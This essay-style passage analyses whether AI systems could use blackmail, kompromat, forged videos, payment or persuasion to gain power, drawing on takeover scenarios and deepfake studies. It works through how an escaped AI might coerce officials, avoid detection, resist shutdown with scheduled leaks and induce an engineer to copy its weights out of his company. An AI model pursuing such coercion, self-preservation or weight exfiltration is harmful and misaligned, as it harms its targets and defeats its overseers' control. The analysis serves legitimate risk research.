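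Researchers would find it hard to fill this gap ethically, because they cannot threaten to expose volunteers' real secrets. They could ask someone to play an executive with an invented affair, but he would lose nothing if the AI carried out its threat, so his response would be a poor guide to what a frightened person would do.

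## Which limits on human blackmailers would bind an AI system

No one has directly tested whether private data would give AI systems power, so people on both sides have to reason from what such a system would have and lack.

### The case that private data would give an AI power

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. It includes a fictional story about Sable, an AI that escapes from the company that built it and needs money to rent computers. One option is to blackmail people whose secrets it has stolen from their computers or inferred from its training text. When the company later sells a small version of Sable to the public, Sable has enough spare capacity to "build a small file on" every person on Earth and decide how to manipulate each of them.

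Hoover needed informants and wiretaps to fill his files, but people may hand their secrets to AI themselves. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that companies will give AIs all the data they can, because an AI that reads customers' email makes them more money than one that doesn't. It notes that Microsoft and Apple are already pushing AI that sees people's email, photos and calendars.

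Holden Karnofsky estimates in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that the computing power needed to train the first AI with human-level skills could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. He assumes for the sake of argument that the copies want to overthrow humanity, and argues that they could recruit human allies through deception, blackmail or sincere promises of good treatment later. The allies would rent servers and buy property in their own names. Threats might also win over political leaders or the heads of companies that run many AIs.

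On this view, an AI needs only a few people in the right jobs and doesn't have to frighten a whole parliament. It can search everyone's mail to find them, and try other methods on those with nothing to hide. *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* quotes an older scenario of Yudkowsky's that requires only one person on the internet who can be "paid, blackmailed, or fooled".

Philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* lists social manipulation as one of six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, he counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined. An AI that much better at manipulating people would hardly need their secrets to influence them.

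### The case that it would not

The same guide quotes an objection by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who denies that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom compares the gap between a superintelligent machine and a human to the gap between a human and a mouse. Davis asks whether it might be more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse, since an elephant has a much larger brain but does not control the lives of mice.

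His objection applies even more strongly to secrets. The Stasi's files did not save it in 1989, and Kuchma and Montesinos had prosecutors or money as well as kompromat. Hempel's informers felt pressure because the state could arrest them or end their careers. An AI with a stolen mailbox has none of these other sources of power.

Visible power also provokes a response. In the discussion under the reading guide, one reader argued that if a trading AI acquired a large share of the world's wealth, people would close the stock markets rather than put up with it. An AI that used blackmail would avoid that reaction only while its targets kept quiet.

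Blackmail plays a small part in Yudkowsky and Soares's story. Sable, the escaped AI, could also steal cryptocurrency, take paid work under a false identity or quietly use chips that a careless company has rented, and the narrator remarks that one of the plans works and it doesn't matter which. Its later helpers include a scientist it expects to take bribes, criminals it has made richer and lonely people it has befriended. If Anyone Builds It's *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* explains that the story was meant to convey how many options an escaped AI would have. Yudkowsky and Soares's case for AI power therefore doesn't depend on blackmail working, so it gives little support to the idea that secrets are the key to that power.

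### Whom the AI works for

An AI acting for itself would lack most of what made historical blackmailers effective, but one working for a ruler can rely on the ruler's police, judges and budget, and only has to do the reading and writing.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) mainly concerns the second kind. It argues that the loss of privacy could help concentrate power, because personal data makes people's behaviour easier to predict, and that a regime able to analyse such data on a mass scale can entrench itself further. This kind follows more directly from the cases of Kuchma and Montesinos, since it doesn't require an AI with aims of its own.

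A company can hold its customers' private messages and has money and lawyers, but it can't arrest anyone, and it would lose customers if they learned that it had used their messages against them. One respondent quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, worries that companies or foreign states could offer AI companions that make people fall in love and then draw information out of them. This is not a finding of the survey, but it describes how a company or state could collect kompromat without tapping phones.

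### Reading the files and writing the demands

AI has loosened the limit on how much a blackmailer can read more than it has loosened any other limit. Carlini and colleagues explain that criminals used to either study one rich victim closely or attack thousands of people in the same crude way. They could not afford to study thousands closely, but a language model can do that work for them.

A language model can also search files in languages the criminal doesn't know. When researchers translated a sample of the Enron emails, a conventional search tool that had found more than 300 passwords in English found only 21 in Arabic, Bengali or Mandarin. The language model's count changed by no more than 6 per cent. In another test, models went through 540 photographs from one researcher's phone and found relatives' dates of birth and medical information on a scanned invoice.

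The ability to read files with little labor matters less for a holder who already knows whom he wants to pressure, since Hoover's staff could read a senator's folder in an afternoon. It matters more for someone searching thousands of people for the one engineer or clerk who has both a useful job and a serious secret.

AI also makes it easier to tailor the demand. Ordinary ransomware locks every victim's files and asks for payment to unlock them, even though some victims have backups and others keep little on their computers. Carlini and colleagues expect a model to look for whatever each victim would pay most to protect. A blackmailer also has to guess how much to demand before the target would do better to refuse, and the target's correspondence contains many clues. Nobody has shown that models can estimate this well, and an AI that asked for slightly too much would be refused or reported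 to the police.

### Staff who leak

Human blackmailers needed helpers, and some of the helpers talked, as Montesinos's bookkeeper did. A ruler who uses AI to transcribe, index and search his files needs fewer helpers, so the risk of leaks limits him less. By Hübert and Little's reasoning, fewer leaks would also let him hold more damaging material on his subordinates.

Somebody still has to maintain the computers, and the ruler still has to give orders. If he types them, the system may keep a record as incriminating as the Kuchma tapes and much easier to copy. A model might also refuse to write the threat. He could look for one with weaker safeguards or have engineers remove them, but those engineers would then know what he wanted it for.

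An AI acting for itself has no human assistants, such as a bookkeeper, who could betray it. But while it runs on its developer's computers, the developer can read its messages and often its written reasoning, whereas the attorney general had no such access to Hoover's thinking.

### Promises to stop

An AI would find it harder than a person to promise credibly that it will stop, so this limit would bind it more tightly. An official blackmailed by Montesinos could at least imagine him handing over the only tape. An official blackmailed by an AI would have no reason to think it had deleted the only copy of a file, and another instance of the same AI might make its own demand. The developer may also replace the AI within months with a version that has access to the same mailbox and made no promise.

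Software can make the threat more believable. An AI could schedule an email to the target's employer and cancel it only if she obeys, which is close to the first of Ellsberg's methods, binding oneself irrevocably. This raises the chance of exposure if she refuses. The AI might also arrange for everything to go out if someone shuts it down. But then she would be exposed if an engineer turned off the server, even if she had obeyed, so she would have less reason to give in.

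A developer could, in principle, put a model in the same situation thousands of times and publish how often it did what it had promised, which nobody could have done with Montesinos. A developer seems unlikely to do this to help its model blackmail people, but a government might.

### Police, courts and publishers

An AI acting for itself can send a prosecutor evidence of a crime, but unlike Kuchma, it cannot make the prosecutor bring or drop a case. This limit on human blackmailers would therefore still apply to it.

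AI may loosen this limit for a government by making offences cheaper to find. If Choy is right about the effects of very cheap detection, a government with a weak tax system might use it to extort more criminals instead of reducing crime, but nobody has tested this on AI surveillance.

Even before modern AI, blackmailers had little need for access to publishers, because anyone could post a video online. A blackmailer who plans to tell a spouse or an employer needs only an address. The recipient still has to believe the message, and an anonymous email from a machine starts with little credibility. Allegations that the recipient can check are the most dangerous. For example, an employer who hears about a false invoice can look in the company's accounts.

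### Retaliation and shutdown

Human blackmailers risked prison, disgrace and retaliation from targets who knew their secrets. An AI cannot be jailed and has no career or marriage to lose. But as long as its owner controls the computers it runs on, the owner can close its email account or switch it off within minutes and retrain it afterwards, which makes it more exposed to retaliation than Hoover was.

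Cold Takes accepts that the possibility of shutdown would make life harder for AIs seeking power, and suggests that human allies could solve the problem by providing property and servers. But an AI would most need blackmail before it has allies, when a single complaint could end the attempt. Once it had safe servers, it could threaten people at much less risk but would have less need to.

If the AI works for a ruler, his officials may not dare to switch it off, and any retaliation falls on him rather than on the AI. He faces the same dangers as Fujimori or Kuchma did, though he may have fewer accomplices.

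### How long a campaign could stay secret

Suppose that an AI approaches 50 officials and that each of them independently reports it with probability 5 per cent. Each one stays silent with probability 0.95, so the chance that none of them reports is

0.95^50 ≈ 0.08

In this example, which uses invented probabilities, an AI blackmailer has only about an 8 per cent chance of staying hidden, even though 19 out of 20 officials would keep quiet. The result depends heavily on the number of targets and on whether they decide independently.

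| Officials approached | Chance that each one reports | Chance that nobody reports |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 8% |
| 10 | 5% | 60% |
| 1 | 5% | 95% |
| 50, with no stated demand | 0.5% | 78% |
| 50, sharing the same fear | 1% or 9%, equally likely | 31% |

The fourth row describes silent leverage. An official who only suspects that the AI office assistant has read her messages has almost nothing to report. But silence also makes the leverage less effective, because officials who haven't been told what to do may not do it.

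In the last row the average chance of a report is still 5 per cent, but the officials have all seen what happened to a colleague who complained last year. If he lost his job, each of them has only a 1 per cent chance of reporting. If he kept it, the chance is 9 per cent. The chance that nobody reports is the average of 0.99^50 and 0.91^50, which is nearly four times as high as in the first row. Shared fear therefore protects a blackmailer much better than the same amount of fear spread at random.

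The number of people an AI must approach depends on its goal. Suppose that 30 per cent of targets obey and 5 per cent report the approach. The AI must approach seven people to have at least a nine in ten chance of coercing one person with access to a server, and the chance that none of them reports it is 70 per cent. It would have to approach about 87 people to get 26 votes in a parliament, and the chance that none of them reports it would fall to about 1 per cent. This supports Yudkowsky and Karnofsky's emphasis on a few well-placed helpers and counts against the idea that an AI could secretly blackmail its way to a majority.

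A report does no damage unless someone believes it and acts. If only one report in five led to an investigation, an AI that threatened the 50 officials in the first row would have a 61 per cent chance of avoiding investigation. An AI posing as a human criminal might have a better chance, because the police would treat each report as ordinary online extortion. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the fictional AI Sable makes its scams look like the work of North Korean hackers. But if the threat comes from a company's own assistant, one believable report could lead engineers to check the logs, where they might find the other 49 threats.

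### Forged scandals

An AI system that can fabricate compromising material doesn't need to find a real secret. The FBI needed only a gossip columnist to spread its false rumour about Jean Seberg, but the CIA's attempt to film a Sukarno lookalike suggests that most agencies long lacked the means to make a convincing fake video. Software can now produce one cheaply.

Fake videos can do harm even when viewers doubt them. In an experiment with 802 people reported in *Beyond Credibility*, participants found a deepfake (an AI-made video) of a politician hard to believe but still thought worse of the politician afterwards. In *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (2026), fake videos influenced even people who said they believed the warning and knew the video was fake. A study described in PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations*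 found that fact-checks made people less likely to believe such videos but did not repair the politicians' reputations. Most of the bad feeling had gone by the end of the week, though a real enemy would presumably keep releasing new videos.

Forgery is better suited to smears than to blackmail. Someone with a real secret may be the only person who knows it, so his silence is worth paying for. A forger's silence is worth much less, because he or anyone else can make another fake video tomorrow, whether or not the target obeys. She might pay to avoid a scandal in the last week before an election, when there is no time for it to fade, but it would make little sense to obey a forger for years.

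### True scandals that politicians call fake

Forgeries also help people with real secrets, who can claim the evidence is false. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron call this benefit the "liar's dividend". Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, measured it in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about a real scandal involving one of four politicians who were no longer active. Some then read an invented statement in which the politician dismissed the story as misinformation, while others saw no response. One version of the statement said nobody can tell what is true any more, and another blamed political opponents.

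Falsely denying the scandal raised support for the politician among participants who had read about it in text, by 0.15 to 0.24 standard deviations in the two experiments that compared text with video. In the first of these, 44 per cent of those who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 per cent of those who read a denial. Even supporters of the opposing party became less opposed to the politician.

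Video was much harder to deny. Only one of four video tests showed a gain, of 0.14 standard deviations, when the politician blamed opponents in November 2022. The same test found no gain in February 2021. More people had heard of deepfakes by the later test, but it also came just after an election, and Schiff and colleagues could not tell which difference explained the gain.

Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, found a much larger effect for video. They showed 182 people in Germany a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech, with a claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a false statement that the clip was a deepfake. Those who read the false statement rated the politician's leadership about 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale.

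The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because they made different comparisons. Schiff and colleagues compared denying a video with staying silent, whereas Grohmann and colleagues compared denying it with apologising, which amounts to admitting the offence. Participants' greater belief that the clip was fake accounted for only about a sixth of the German effect. Much of the rest may reflect a poor reaction to an apology for being drunk at work. The German sample was also small and mostly students. Still, Grohmann and colleagues reasonably object that about half of the earlier videos were somewhat familiar to participants, which could have made them harder to deny. They ran their own experiment in early 2024, and people have seen many more convincing fakes since.

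If false denials work, exposure does less harm to a target, who then has less reason to obey. A blackmailer can respond by looking for evidence that others can check, such as a bank transfer, or by telling someone who already has suspicions. Both studies measured what strangers thought of politicians, and a false denial may be less convincing to a husband who has his wife's telephone bill in front of him.

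The doubt also spreads to authentic material. Schiff and colleagues mention a video that showed Gabon's president in good health. Claims that it was a deepfake helped set off an unsuccessful coup. A politician smeared with a forgery may likewise find that nobody believes a truthful denial.

### Payment, persuasion and useful service

An AI could also pay people to help it. In February 2026 the website rentahuman.ai began letting AI agents pay people in cryptocurrency for tasks such as collecting parcels or photographing buildings. *Rentahuman.ai is a stunt, but the architecture is real* (Whatcott, 2026) reports that more than 400,000 people signed up within weeks. Signing up is free, so the number does not show how many did any work or would do anything illegal. But it suggests that an AI with money could find people for small jobs without threatening anyone. A paid helper also has less reason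 to go to the police than a blackmailed one.

Persuasion could work on people who would refuse money. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which the chief security engineer of a leading AI company, known for insisting on strict rules, has become deeply attached to an AI. The AI tells him that it is sad because a newer version will probably replace it. He might then copy its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, out of the company to preserve it. He is also the kind of person most likely to report blackmail, since he would be reporting it to his own department.

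In the scenario, the employee hides his attachment to the AI because he knows it would alarm his colleagues. If he then stole the weights, the AI would have evidence that could send him to prison. An AI might therefore get its best kompromat from people it had never threatened, as the Stasi did from its willing informers.

An AI may gain more influence by being useful than by blackmail, because being useful requires no conspiracy. *If Anyone Builds It* imagines an AI that can talk only to one woman, Alice, who carries out its designs for new technology. If she doesn't fully understand the designs, the AI is acting through her, whether or not it has manipulated her. An official who lets an AI assistant draft her letters and summarise her reports is in a milder version of the same position, and she would have no reason to report it.

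Unlike all of these, blackmail can work on an unwilling person whom the AI can't afford to pay. That makes it most attractive to an AI that is short of money and time, such as one facing replacement next week. An AI with months to prepare would usually do better by being helpful.

### Lessons from human cases that may not transfer

Stasi handlers preferred money and conviction to blackmail partly because they couldn't supervise a resentful informer. An AI that reads everything the informer writes could notice when he leaves something out. Threats might then work for tasks that used to need goodwill, though the informer could still keep his best information off the computer.

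The Leipzig marches are a more worrying example. The Stasi had no time to threaten each marcher, but a government with AI could write 70,000 different messages in an evening, each mentioning the recipient's job, children and most embarrassing secret. Reporting the messages would not help, because the reports would go to the same government. The government would still need officials willing to carry out the punishments, though. In such a large crowd, many marchers might expect it to punish only a few hundred of them, and they could decide to march anyway.
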